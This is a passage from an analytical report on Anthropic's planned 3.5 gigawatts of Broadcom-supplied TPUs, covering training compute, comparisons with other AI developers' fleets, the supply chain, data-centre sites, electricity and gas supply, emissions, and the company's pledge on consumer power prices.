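The training run these totals describe will almost certainly never happen, partly because of the choice of chip. Google recommends the 8t for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. The 8i comes in pods about an eighth of the size and suits a later stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to the better ones. Making those attempts is inference, which the 8i does well. If Tan's plan holds, the Broadcom portion will give Anthropic more additional capacity for reinforcement learning and serving customers than for pre-training.

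Chips at separate sites can train a single model together fairly efficiently. In one common method, each group of chips holds its own copy of the model and works through different examples. The groups then combine their adjustments before starting the next step, so they all wait for the slowest. Google trained Gemini 2.5 this way on several 8,960-chip pods across more than one data centre. Jouppi and colleagues reported that the system spent 93% of its time making progress, compared with 97% on a similar measure for the smaller Gemini 1.0 run.

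But those pods held thousands of chips each, and the 3.5-gigawatt fleet would have millions. Google's network for the 8t connects up to 134,000 chips in one fabric. Together, those chips would use about 220 megawatts on the middle estimate. Gupta and Mugazambi wrote that Google's software can extend a training cluster beyond a million chips. A million 8t chips would be a little under half of an all-8t fleet and could do about 1.5 × 10²⁸ operations in 90 days. These are design limits, and Google hasn't described a real run of that size.

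Breakdowns get harder to manage as a training run grows. One host computer controls four Ironwoods, so 2.9 million of them need about 730,000 hosts. Even if every host worked 99.9% of the time, about 730 would be down at any moment. Google's optical switches can swap in a spare rack, but the run then has to restart from its last saved state and repeat the work done since.

Anthropic also needs the chips to serve customers and run experiments. The hardware will arrive in stages, so the last chips may not be running when an early training job begins. A 90-day run on a quarter of the fleet could still perform nearly 8 × 10²⁷ operations, about twice the ceiling for OpenAI in 2025.

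### How does this compare with what the AI companies have?

In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of the computing power that five developers were using at the end of 2025. The estimates cover research, training and inference, but exclude chips that a parent company uses for other purposes or rents to outsiders.

| Developer | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
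| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The five add up to about 6.1 million, slightly less than the middle estimate for the 3.5 gigawatts. Google's entire stock of AI chips, including those it rents out, was about 5 million. The worldwide total had passed 15 million H100 equivalents and 10 gigawatts by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The Broadcom portion alone would come to nearly half that number of H100 equivalents.

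The 3.5 gigawatts would provide about 2.5 times the power of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 but 5.7 times the computing, because much of that fleet's hardware is older. Epoch AI assumed that about half of the fleet's power went to Trainium2, an older and less efficient Amazon chip.

Anthropic may also have started with less capacity than Epoch AI estimated. The estimate relies on an OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's electrical capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's, but according to press reports, Anthropic spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI suggested several ways to reconcile the two figures, including that Anthropic's chips may be cheaper or that it may have added most of its capacity late in the year.

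The comparison makes Anthropic look better than it should because it sets chips that will arrive from 2027 against what everyone had in 2025. OpenAI tripled its capacity each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reported that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. If OpenAI kept tripling its capacity, it would have about 17 gigawatts at the end of 2027.

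In a document for investors, OpenAI said it expected Anthropic to reach seven or eight gigawatts by the end of 2027, according to Blockport's *OpenAI says 1.9 GW compute; Anthropic cites deals, $30B*. OpenAI was competing with Anthropic for those investors and had a motive to understate its rival's capacity. If the forecast is right and Broadcom delivers all 3.5 gigawatts by then, they would be nearly half of Anthropic's capacity. Ibarra and colleagues expect Anthropic to overtake Google DeepMind in TPU use by 2029.

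## When and where will the chips be installed?

Broadcom plans to ship Anthropic more than 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs in 2027, but many of them will probably not be running until 2028. Parts are scarce, and finished buildings with enough power may be even scarcer. Public reports do not confirm a site for any of these TPUs. The best-known sites will hold TPUs that Anthropic ordered in 2025 and have little spare room.

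### From factory to running site

A TPU starts on a silicon wafer, a disc about 30 centimetres wide. TSMC spends months building circuits on the wafer in many layers, then cuts it into separate chips. Only TSMC's most advanced production lines can make these chips, and Google and Broadcom compete with Nvidia, Apple and others for time on those lines.

The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed right beside it so that data travels only a few millimetres. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the world's HBM. *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026) reports that all three invested in Anthropic in May 2026, but doesn't connect the investments with any promise to supply memory.

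Advanced packaging joins the processor to its memory. A factory places both on a thin layer of silicon wiring, then mounts the assembly on a substrate, a small board that carries power and signals in and out. A fault at this stage can ruin a working processor along with several working memory stacks.

An assembler then fits the packaged chips onto trays, adds host processors, cooling and network cables, and fills a rack. The optical links between racks need lasers, which Broadcom makes. According to CRN, Charlie Kawwas, who runs Broadcom's chip division, said the company had enlarged its laser factories in 2026 and expected to expand them significantly over the next two years. Since Broadcom now says it sells chips rather than racks, another company probably has to assemble the racks for 2027, and a delay in assembly would delay the installation of finished chips.

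The last stage is installation. The building, known in the industry as the shell, needs transformers, pumps, pipes and fibre before the first rack can run. A crew then has to connect each rack to power and coolant, wire the racks into pods and test them for faults before Anthropic can use the chips.

### What was in short supply in 2026?

Tan told analysts in September 2026 that Broadcom's forecasts depend on its supply of advanced wafers, substrates and HBM, and on which of its customers' data-centre sites will be ready (Statementdog, *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*). Broadcom is opening its own substrate factory in Singapore during fiscal 2027, which began last month and ends around the start of November 2027. Tan expected the factory to relieve "a key part of our supply bottlenecks".

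Tan also said that Broadcom had already secured the supplies it needs to meet its 2027 and 2028 forecasts, and that demand exceeded those forecasts. If he is right, the parts shortage limits only how far Broadcom can exceed them. The contracted parts still have to be delivered, though, and Broadcom depends on factories it doesn't own for the wafers and memory.

Memory shortages could apparently delay installation in two ways. CRN reported that Broadcom doesn't supply memory to its customers, but that the shortage can still delay their use of its chips. Yet Broadcom's finance chief, Amie Thuener, said on the same call that the growing amount of memory in its AI chips was reducing its gross margin, which makes sense only if Broadcom pays for that memory. Broadcom probably buys the HBM inside the package, while customers have to find ordinary memory for the host computers. A shortage of HBM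 would stop TPUs from leaving the factory, and finished TPUs would sit unused if customers couldn't get enough ordinary memory.

The design of the new chip, TPU 8i, looks like a smaller risk. In the quarter that ended on 2 August, Broadcom delivered Ironwood in volume to Anthropic and Google, and began production shipments of the 8i to Google. Tan described the 8t as the version from MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip company, and said the 8i was shipping first even though work on the 8t had started earlier. His account also makes it less likely that the Broadcom portion will contain many 8t chips.

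With the 8i in production and most of the parts under contract, late buildings are the most likely reason for delay in 2027.

### What has Broadcom told investors?

Broadcom's forecasts for Anthropic rose several times in 2026. The table shows each update.

| Date | For 2026 | For 2027 | For 2028 | Forecast of AI chip revenue, by fiscal year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $21 billion of orders | – | – | – |
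| March 2026 | 1 GW | more than 3 GW | – | – |
| April 2026 | – | about 3.5 GW, "beginning in 2027" | – | – |
| June 2026 | over 1 GW | another 5 GW, beginning in 2027 | – | $56 billion in 2026, over $100 billion in 2027 |
| September 2026 | 1 GW | 5 GW | a further 10 GW | $58 billion in 2026, about $115 billion in 2027, $230 billion in 2028 |

SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on 4 March that Tan expected Anthropic to buy more than three gigawatts of TPUs in 2027. The 3.5 gigawatts that Broadcom disclosed in April are therefore probably a firmer figure for the same expansion rather than an addition to it. The March forecast also suggests that Broadcom expected to deliver most of the chips in 2027, although the company announced only that access would begin that year.

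The next change came in June, when Tan spoke of five gigawatts "beginning in 2027", according to AllMind's *AVGO Q2 2026 Earnings Call*. At that point, MarketBeat recorded more than $30 billion of AI chip bookings from all customers, with orders extending into 2028. By September Tan had dropped "beginning" and said he expected Anthropic to deploy the five gigawatts in 2027. He also claimed a "clear line of sight" to ten more in 2028, but Broadcom has announced no signed order for those ten.

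Broadcom's latest results are from September, as it usually reports its final quarter in December. Its AI chip revenue rose from $10.8 billion in the second fiscal quarter to $16.7 billion in the third. It forecast $21.7 billion for the fourth, partly because it was speeding up Ironwood deliveries to Anthropic. Tan expects Anthropic to be the largest customer for Broadcom's custom AI chips in both 2027 and 2028.

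The revenue forecasts don't show how many chips will be running. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, added up the plans for all customers and got about 10 gigawatts in 2027 and 20 in 2028. He divided the revenue by those totals and got $11 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt. Tan accepted the 30-gigawatt total as a measure of demand but said Broadcom expected somewhat less to go into production over the two years, because a building has to be ready before the chips can go in. He was confident only that Broadcom would ship about $350 billion of AI chips.

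If fewer gigawatts ship, each must bring in more revenue than Rasgon's figure. At $15 billion per gigawatt, for example, the two-year forecast would cover 23 gigawatts instead of 30. Anthropic's 2026 orders came to about $21 billion for one gigawatt, but they were for finished racks, so a lower price for chips alone is plausible.

Mizuho estimated in April that Broadcom would earn $42 billion from Anthropic in 2027. At the lower price of $11.5 billion per gigawatt, that would buy about 3.6 gigawatts rather than two, so Mizuho may have expected the whole Broadcom portion to ship in 2027.

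Broadcom's five gigawatts for 2027 may not include TPUs in Google's cloud, judging by the company's other figures. Its financing platform with Apollo and Blackstone is meant to pay for more than 20 gigawatts for Anthropic and OpenAI by the end of 2028. Tan's forecasts over the three years add up to 16 gigawatts for Anthropic and a little over six for OpenAI, and the total of about 22 matches the platform's goal. Since the platform buys hardware that the AI companies lease for themselves, the match suggests that all five gigawatts for 2027 go through Broadcom, and that the Broadcom portion has grown from 3.5 to five. This evidence is only suggestive, because a company can round such totals however it likes.

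### Anthropic Direct

Under Anthropic Direct, Anthropic brings its own leased chips to data centres that outside partners build and run. Tan expects this to become the normal arrangement. When an analyst asked how much say AI companies have over chips while cloud providers control the buildings, Tan conceded that the AI companies depend on other companies' clouds for now, but said they were already moving towards running their own data centres.

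The buildings and the chips are separate decisions because the buildings are leased for longer. Anthropic's TPU lease lasts five years, but the building lease at Lake Mariner in New York, one of the sites for its earlier TPUs, lasts ten, with options to extend for ten more, according to Epoch AI. In Kentucky, Anthropic has leased a campus for 20 years, long enough for four successive five-year generations of chips.

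Anthropic can therefore secure a building first and choose the hardware later. This makes sense when power and construction take years to arrange and a new TPU appears about once a year. The choice is still limited, because builders need to know roughly how much power and cooling each rack will use, and a hall built for TPU pods might need changes before it could take other hardware. Unlike a cloud customer, Anthropic also risks owing rent on an empty hall if the chips are late, or lease payments on chips it can't switch on if they arrive before the building is ready.

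Anthropic uses various partners for its data centres. In August 2026 it arranged for Macquarie, an Australian investment group, and GIC, one of Singapore's state investment funds, to own and pay for new data centres in the United States. Anthropic will rent them, according to *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* (Dina, 2026). Neither the sites nor the chips they will house are publicly known, though the arrangement would suit leased TPUs.

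Vaughan reported in *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* that Anthropic has signed about $530 billion of data-centre leasing deals and is pressing its partners to finish sooner, because each server that starts earlier could be very profitable. A shortage of capacity already affects its customers. The technology analyst Nick Patience cited a November survey in which 62% of companies using Claude said that usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Google's Gemini. To fill the gap, Anthropic buys short-term computing power at higher prices. Cape Fear Advisors put the cost at $5.0 billion for a single quarter.

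### Fluidstack and the known sites

On 12 November 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that it would invest $50 billion in American data centres. It named Fluidstack as its partner and Texas and New York as the first locations. It expected sites to open throughout 2026 and the project to create about 800 permanent jobs and 2,400 construction jobs.

At each site, a developer contributes land, a power connection and permits, and sets up a separate company to borrow money and own the data centre. Fluidstack leases the finished halls from that company and starts paying rent on each one when it is handed over. Anthropic pays Fluidstack for the space and for installing and running the hardware.

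Using several developers lets construction go ahead in several places at once, but it also means relying heavily on Fluidstack, a young company. SiliconANGLE's *AI data center builder Fluidstack raises $830M at $7.5B valuation* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $7.5 billion when it raised $830 million in July 2026. By then Fluidstack was responsible for more than a gigawatt of Anthropic's data centres, and Google had promised to cover some of the rent if Fluidstack couldn't pay.

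Epoch AI identified five Fluidstack sites from their owners' borrowing. The table adds the Kentucky campus, which Anthropic leased without Fluidstack. The locations and some of the construction details come from Data Center Observer's *Fluidstack*, an unofficial dataset from around May 2026, so construction may have progressed since.

| Site | Owner or developer | IT power | Timing and status |
|---|---|---|---|
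| Lake Mariner, Barker, New York | TeraWulf | 378 MW | Under construction in about May; TeraWulf was collecting data-centre rent by the third quarter |
| Barber Lake, Texas | Cipher | 207 MW | Cipher booked its first data-centre rent in the third quarter |
| Abernathy, Texas | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | Financed by August |
| River Bend, St. Francisville, Louisiana | Hut 8 | 245 MW | Under construction in about May |
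| Meridian Arc, New Lebanon, Indiana | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | Awaiting permits in about May; financed by August |
| Hawesville, Kentucky | TeraWulf | 401 MW | First phase due in the second half of 2027 |

The rent at the first two sites is encouraging but not conclusive, because TeraWulf and Cipher reported it for their whole businesses and some of it may come from other tenants. The Indiana entry relies on a small inference that Data Center Observer's New Lebanon project is Meridian Arc. Data Center Observer doesn't use that name, but the project has the same partners and the same 430 megawatts.

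The public evidence is stronger for some sites than for others. In its pledge, Anthropic confirmed only the partnership with Fluidstack and the sites' first two states, New York and Texas. The Louisiana and Indiana sites are known mainly from their developers' financing. Smalera, summarizing press reports in June, wrote that the leased TPUs would go to New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana, the same states as the five Fluidstack sites. But those reports concerned a lease of about $36 billion that finances the gigawatt due in 2026, not the capacity that starts in 2027.

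Anthropic's later lease of the Kentucky campus runs for 20 years and costs $19 billion, and TeraWulf left its joint venture with Fluidstack at the same time, according to ServerNews' *Anthropic потратит $19 млрд на аренду у TeraWulf ЦОД Jusitified Data* (2026). Anthropic seems willing to deal directly with landlords once it knows them. The campus's opening date fits the Broadcom portion well, but nobody has publicly confirmed that the campus will hold TPUs.

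Google owns none of these buildings. It has guaranteed Fluidstack's rent, which has caused some confusion, but it doesn't operate the Fluidstack sites. The TPUs that Anthropic rents through Google Cloud are in Google's own data centres, which the April announcements didn't name.

### How much of the 3.5 gigawatts has a known site?

None of the 3.5 gigawatts is certain to go to the five Fluidstack sites. These sites have 1.43 gigawatts of IT power, and Epoch AI matches them with the "more than 1 GW" of TPUs from Anthropic's earlier orders. That would leave at most about 0.4 gigawatts for the expansion.

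The spare room may well be in Indiana, because the other four sites add up to 998 megawatts, almost exactly the one gigawatt of Ironwood that Broadcom planned to deliver in 2026. Indiana is also the largest of the five sites and was the least advanced in the spring. It could therefore receive some of the first TPU 8i chips, although the June reports listed it as a destination for the earlier hardware.

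If all the spare room and the whole Kentucky campus went to the Broadcom portion, they would cover about 0.8 of the 3.5 gigawatts. The remaining 2.7 gigawatts would need about nine more sites the size of the average Fluidstack site, some of which could be the Macquarie and GIC data centres.

The $50 billion pledge probably doesn't cover most of the buildings and hardware for the 3.5 gigawatts. Investors have committed $34.5 billion for the first gigawatt of TPUs and $15.2 billion for the five Fluidstack buildings, a total of $49.7 billion, which nearly uses up the pledge. Anthropic hasn't published a breakdown of the $50 billion, so the close match could be a coincidence.

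A similar gap exists across all of Anthropic's suppliers. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026), a study by a group that tracks the industry's pollution, found that Anthropic had contracts for 15 gigawatts by October 2026, but could link only 5.9 to 9.6 gigawatts to specific sites. That leaves 5.4 to 9.1 gigawatts without a known location, more than enough to include the entire Broadcom portion. Some of the missing sites may exist under undisclosed contracts, since developers often hide a tenant's name until they have permits and financing.

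### Will the buildings be ready in time?

Broadcom plans to ship more capacity in 2027 than Anthropic is expected to add. Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter post on the construction effort, charts Anthropic's capacity from all suppliers as 1.4 gigawatts in 2025, 5 in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and over 15 in 2028. The 2027 increase is 4.5 gigawatts, but Broadcom alone hopes to supply 5 that year, and Amazon and others will also be adding capacity.

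The chart shows growth of a little over ten gigawatts over 2027 and 2028, while Broadcom forecasts 15. The chart may leave out orders that Anthropic hasn't signed yet, which could account for much of the difference in 2028. Unsigned orders are a weaker explanation for the 2027 difference, because buildings for that year should already be under construction. Chips that Broadcom ships in late 2027 will probably start running in 2028, which may explain some of that difference.

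The delays reported so far concern other parts of Anthropic's plans. Patience wrote in November that Lambda, a smaller cloud company that mainly rents out Nvidia GPUs, had missed a lease deadline, which gives Anthropic the right to end a $34.9 billion contract. A further $44.6 billion of capacity from another cloud company, Nscale, depends on money Nscale hasn't raised yet.

These problems could make the TPUs more important, because Anthropic has few replacements coming soon. It expects only $4.3 billion of its $213.8 billion in conditional or terminable arrangements by the end of September 2027, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

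Permits can also delay a site. Anthropic wants to use a 1.44-gigawatt campus in Queensland, Australia, about as large as all five Fluidstack sites combined. In late November, the state government told the local council to delay its decision for 60 business days while the state finishes new rules for data centres, according to Voltgrid News' *Anthropic Queensland Data Centre* (2026). A unit of the oil company Shell had objected to the project a few days earlier. Anthropic hasn't linked the campus to its TPU orders and has said that the vast majority of the capacity from the April agreement will be in the United States. But if some of the 3.5 gigawatts were meant for Queensland, construction there would be unlikely to begin before the spring of 2027.

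## Where will the electricity come from, and who bears its costs?

The expansion would use about 30.7 terawatt-hours of electricity a year if it ran continuously at 3.5 gigawatts, or 0.7% of what the United States generates. In the first few years, most of that will probably come from natural gas, some of it burned in generators beside the data centres. Anthropic has promised to pay for any rise in consumers' electricity prices that its data centres cause. It has not explained how it will measure this, and the promise does not cover several kinds of cost.

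### How much electricity is that?

The basic sum multiplies the power by the number of hours in a year:

3.5 gigawatts × 8,760 hours = 30,660 gigawatt-hours ≈ 30.7 terawatt-hours

A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, the unit used on household bills. Actual consumption will be reduced by chips drawing less than their maximum power while they wait for data or work. Cooling will add to the total if the 3.5 gigawatts covers only power for IT equipment.

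The Better Data Center Project estimates that Anthropic's power use will cause 32 million tonnes of emissions in 2028. Given the group's figure for emissions per unit of electricity, this implies the sites will draw about 80% of their contracted power on average. The table applies that inferred 80% to the possible meanings of 3.5 gigawatts, using Epoch AI's range for cooling and electrical losses.

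| Meaning of 3.5 GW | Average load | Site power relative to IT power | Electricity per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic sum | 100% | not counted | 30.7 TWh |
| Site power | 80% | already included | 24.5 TWh |
| IT power, efficient site | 80% | 1.1 times | 27.0 TWh |
| IT power, inefficient site | 80% | 1.7 times | 41.7 TWh |

New buildings should be near the efficient end, so the basic sum is a fair working figure and perhaps slightly high.

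US power plants generate roughly 4,270 terawatt-hours a year, estimated by dividing the sector's total emissions by its average emissions per megawatt-hour. The 3.5-gigawatt Broadcom portion would use 0.7% of that, and the whole five-gigawatt agreement about 1%. By the Better Data Center Project's conversions, 3.5 gigawatts could supply around 2.6 million homes or meet about 6.5% of California's peak demand. The Kleinman Center, an energy policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, cites a federal laboratory's projection that all data centres could use 12% of US electricity by 2028. The Broadcom portion would be around a seventeenth of that.

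The load is harder to supply than its share of the national total suggests, because the electricity has to reach a few places over lines that utilities built for much smaller customers.

### How does a data centre get connected to the grid?

A developer first asks the local utility for a certain amount of power by a certain date. Engineers then simulate the grid with the new load added, usually at the hours of highest demand, and look for lines and transformers that would overload. The utility works out which upgrades would prevent these overloads, what they would cost and how long they would take. Once the developer signs an agreement and puts down money, the utility can build the substation and any new lines. The site also needs a contract for the electricity itself, with the utility or, in states that allow it, another seller.

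The wait for power depends largely on whether the site already has a large grid connection, so it can vary more between two sites in one state than between states. The Information reported in 2025 that in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI has a large site, the grid operator could supply only eight of up to 20 planned buildings until new transmission lines were ready, which would take several years. Anthropic complained in a 2025 policy report of "yearslong delays" from overlapping permits, approvals for transmission lines and grid connections.

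Some of the delay comes from requests that will never lead to a data centre. Chris Crosby, who runs the developer Compass, said on Heatmap's podcast *Load-Bearing* that land speculators hold many places in the queue for sites they can't build themselves. Utilities and regulators then plan for demand that may not appear. Compass takes a different risk by securing power and starting work on a site before it has a tenant, so a company like Anthropic can arrive late and use a connection someone else requested years earlier. A standard Compass building has 40 megawatts of IT power, so the Broadcom portion would fill about 88 of them.

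Texas, which has two of the known Fluidstack sites, tightened its rules in 2025 with Senate Bill 6. Customers who want 75 megawatts or more have to pay for the initial study and disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state. Sites that connect after 2025 also need equipment that lets the grid operator cut their power in an emergency. The disclosure rule should remove some duplicate requests, but it doesn't make transmission lines faster to build.

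Equipment is another cause of delay. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that transformers, turbines, generators and substations can take years to obtain (Hong, *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers*, 2026). It also warned that slow energy and water connections could hold up new computing capacity (Heatmap, *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Is Worried About Data Center Power*, 2026).

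### Why burn gas on site?

A developer that can't wait for a grid connection can put generators beside the data centre. This is called "behind-the-meter" power because the electricity never passes through the utility's meter. The Better Data Center Project estimates that about a quarter of Anthropic's contracted power, or 2.5 gigawatts, will come from on-site gas.

In late September 2026, Anthropic also agreed to pay $3.4 billion for 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports*. OnePWR Solutions, a Texas power supplier, had ordered them from Caterpillar about two years earlier but lacked the money to complete the purchase. Anthropic had planned to buy electricity from OnePWR but instead took over the orders and the installation. The generators should become available over the next two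 years. Taking over the existing orders may have saved Anthropic about two years of waiting.

The gas generators work out at $2 billion per gigawatt, including some installation. The chips cost $11.5 billion per gigawatt at the midpoint of Stacy Rasgon's estimate of Broadcom's prices. If they last five years, that is $2.3 billion a year, whether or not they run. A year of idle chips would therefore cost more than the generators that could have powered them, which explains why an AI company might choose gas even where grid electricity would be cheaper.

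The public doesn't know where the generators will go, and no published source links them to TPUs. The generators could supply up to half of the 3.5 gigawatts, or less once Anthropic sets some aside as spares.

Only some jurisdictions allow on-site gas generation, and Anthropic expects data-centre operators in those places to compete for the same gas and pipeline capacity, Hong reported. The available machines also tend to be inefficient. A modern combined-cycle plant uses the hot exhaust from its gas turbine to make steam for a second turbine. Simple-cycle turbines and engines are quicker to install but let most of that heat escape. The Better Data Center Project found that they make up 80% of the on-site capacity planned for Anthropic.

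### How much carbon dioxide would it emit?

The formula is:

emissions = electricity used × emissions per unit of electricity

For gas, the second term depends on how much fuel a generator needs per megawatt-hour. Burning a million British thermal units (Btu) of gas releases about 53 kilograms of carbon dioxide. A typical engine needs around nine million Btu to generate a megawatt-hour, so it emits about 478 kilograms. The gas rows below use typical fuel needs for each kind of plant, and the other two rows use figures from the Better Data Center Project.

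| Source of the electricity | Kilograms per megawatt-hour | Emissions from 30.7 TWh |
|---|---|---|
| Average US grid | 348 | 10.7 million tonnes |
| Combined-cycle gas plant | 398 | 12.2 million tonnes |
| Gas engines | 478 | 14.7 million tonnes |
| Estimated mix for Anthropic's US sites | 469–488 | 14.4–15.0 million tonnes |
| Simple-cycle gas turbines | 584 | 17.9 million tonnes |

The range is about 0.7% to 1.2% of US power-sector emissions in 2025. The estimate for Anthropic's own mix is close to the 15 million tonnes that Google reported for all the electricity it bought in 2025, before subtracting its purchases of renewable energy. The gas figures would be higher if they included methane that leaks from wells and pipelines.

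Much of the disagreement over such numbers is about which power plants to count. The average grid figure includes wind, solar and nuclear plants that would run with or without Anthropic. The Better Data Center Project instead counted the plants that would produce more because of the added demand. These are mostly gas and coal plants, since wind and solar farms already produce all they can in most hours. It estimated that gas would supply 87% of Anthropic's power in 2028 and coal 11%. This method is better for the first years after a site opens. It becomes less reliable over 20 years, because steady demand also affects which new plants companies build, and some of those could be solar or nuclear.

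Anthropic could change the estimate by paying for new clean power near its sites. It says it is working to add geothermal, wind and solar, but the Better Data Center Project found public renewable commitments only in Norway and Canada, and none in the United States.

Climate groups have criticised Anthropic for this. Yoder (2026) reported in *Even the 'good guys' of AI are locking in fossil fuels* that Greenpeace accused the company of asking investors to help throw the planet "into the climate furnace". In *The Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic's IPO*, Worland (2026) connected the problem to the company's move into dedicated data centres. Cloud companies chose the power source when Anthropic only rented space from them, but Anthropic now makes more of those choices itself.

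Gas generators also emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs, help form smog and, unlike carbon dioxide, do most of their harm nearby. Climate Power's *Anthropic Is Now a Worse-Polluting Data Center Company Than Elon Musk* (2026) ranked Anthropic's air pollution above that of SpaceX's AI business, which is notorious for its gas turbines near Memphis. Climate Power is a campaign group, and its ranking seems to include equipment that isn't running yet, so it is a better guide to the pollution Anthropic's plans could cause than to pollution today.

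### Why do the power contracts outlast the chips?

Some of Anthropic's power and data-centre contracts have initial terms of 20 years, with a price that rises every year, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*. Its account of the prospectus describes other terms that put most of the risk on Anthropic:

- Some payments are take-or-pay, meaning that Anthropic owes a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity.
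- Anthropic pays the fuel costs at some planned sites with on-site gas, and there is no cap.
- Anthropic has guaranteed up to $500 million of a US data-centre landlord's contract to buy power, so it may have to pay if the landlord doesn't.

None of these terms is publicly tied to the Broadcom portion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Bears Fuel Costs for Planned Gas-Powered Data Centers* (2026) reported that Anthropic's filing doesn't connect the fuel terms to the OnePWR generators either.

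A rough calculation suggests Anthropic could afford higher gas prices under the fuel clause. Running 1.7 gigawatts of engines at 80% load would produce 11.9 terawatt-hours a year, so each $1 rise in the price of gas per million Btu would cost Anthropic about $107 million a year. Chips for the same 1.7 gigawatts would cost around $3.9 billion a year on Rasgon's figures, so gas prices would have to rise enormously before fuel became the main expense.

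The length of the power contracts is a bigger risk. The TPU leases last only five years, and Anthropic orders computing 12 to 18 months ahead. If it lost customers, it could let the chip leases expire and order no more, but it would still owe 15 years of payments for power. Builders want long contracts because a gas plant or substation takes decades to pay for itself, and lenders need a customer committed to paying. Global Data Center Hub argued that chips can serve as security for a chip lease, while a gas plant built for one customer offers no similar fallback.

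That argument is too strong for some of the equipment. Caterpillar sells generators to many industries, so an owner could move or resell them, though probably at a loss. A site with a working power supply may also be easier to rent out than five-year-old TPUs, as long as power stays scarce. The long contracts would hurt Anthropic most if demand for AI fell across the industry, because other tenants would then be hard to find.

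### What has Anthropic promised electricity customers?

In February 2026, Anthropic promised to "cover electricity price increases that consumers face from our data centers". This is a new commitment about other people's bills, and it is narrower than some reports suggested. *Anthropic pledges to cover data center electricity costs* (Plautz, 2026) described it as a promise to pay the full cost of the electricity the data centres use, which any customer has to do anyway.

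Anthropic said it would pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres, including any share that the utility would normally spread across its customers. It also said it would "work to bring" enough new generation online to match its needs. Until that generation exists, it would work with utilities and outside experts to estimate how much its demand raises prices, and cover the increase.

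Anthropic also plans to cut its data centres' power use when demand peaks. This could save other customers a lot of money, because utilities size power plants and lines for the few busiest hours of the year. A data centre that can shut down or switch to its own generators in those hours needs less new equipment on the grid.

The promise applies directly only where Anthropic works with partners to develop data centres for its own use. Where it leases space in existing data centres, it is only "exploring further ways" to address the effect on prices. The 3.5 gigawatts will mostly need dedicated sites, so the promise probably covers those sites, but probably not the 1.5 gigawatts or so that Anthropic is thought to be renting through Google Cloud.

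Anthropic had commercial and political reasons to make the offer. OpenAI and Microsoft had already made similar commitments, and the week before, New York senators had introduced a bill to pause new data-centre permits, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The White House was also drafting an agreement with technology companies and later promoted a "Ratepayer Protection Pledge".

### How would anyone measure a price increase?

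The cost of connecting a site is the easier part, since the utility's study lists the upgrades and their prices. The effect on the electricity market is much harder to measure. In principle it is:

extra cost to others = (price with the data centre − price without it) × electricity others use

Suppose the other customers in a region use 100 terawatt-hours a year and a new data centre raises the average price by $1 per megawatt-hour. Together they would pay an extra $100 million a year. A household that uses ten megawatt-hours a year would pay $10 more, too little to notice among the other changes on its bill.

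Nobody can observe what the price would have been without the data centre, so an expert has to estimate it by running a model of the market with the site removed. The estimate depends on assumptions that reasonable experts would make differently. The data centre did more to raise prices if a power company would have built a new plant anyway than if the plant exists only because of the data centre. When several data centres arrive together, a site's estimated effect on prices is smaller if the model adds it first, while there is spare supply, than if the model adds it last.

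Anthropic didn't commit to a method, an independent auditor or a way to return money to households. A company that chooses the experts and the model could keep its promise as written and still pay too little. State utility regulators could fix this by approving the method and building the payments into electricity rates.

### Which costs could still reach households?

Between 2022 and 2024, customers in seven states of PJM, a large grid region in the eastern United States, took on $4.4 billion in costs for transmission upgrades for data centres, according to the Kleinman Center. US electricity prices rose 7.1% in 2025, more than twice the rate of inflation. Data centres are the main cause, according to several reports, though fuel prices and ageing equipment also raise bills.

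Other customers could still bear some costs even if Anthropic pays everything it has promised. New load at one site can overload lines far away, and it is often a matter of judgement whether an upgrade there was "needed" for the connection. Anthropic will pay for upgrades gradually, through its monthly electricity charges. If it closed a site early, the utility might have to recover the remaining cost from other customers, unless the contract included an exit fee.

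The more serious gap in the promise is that it covers electricity prices but not gas bills. On-site gas generators look good under its terms because they avoid most grid upgrades, but they compete for fuel with homes that heat with gas and with gas power plants that supply the grid. If many AI companies use such generators, households could pay more for heating even where no data centre raised their electricity rates.

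Taxpayers may also contribute. Texas exempts data centres from sales tax, and the research group Good Jobs First puts the projected cost at nearly $3.3 billion (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

Allison Clements, who hosted the interview with Crosby, said regulators have had to learn about the data-centre industry very quickly. When she left the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission in June 2024, it was only beginning to discuss data centres. Crosby argued that regulators share the blame for higher prices because some of their policies had raised rates.

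### How much water will the sites use?

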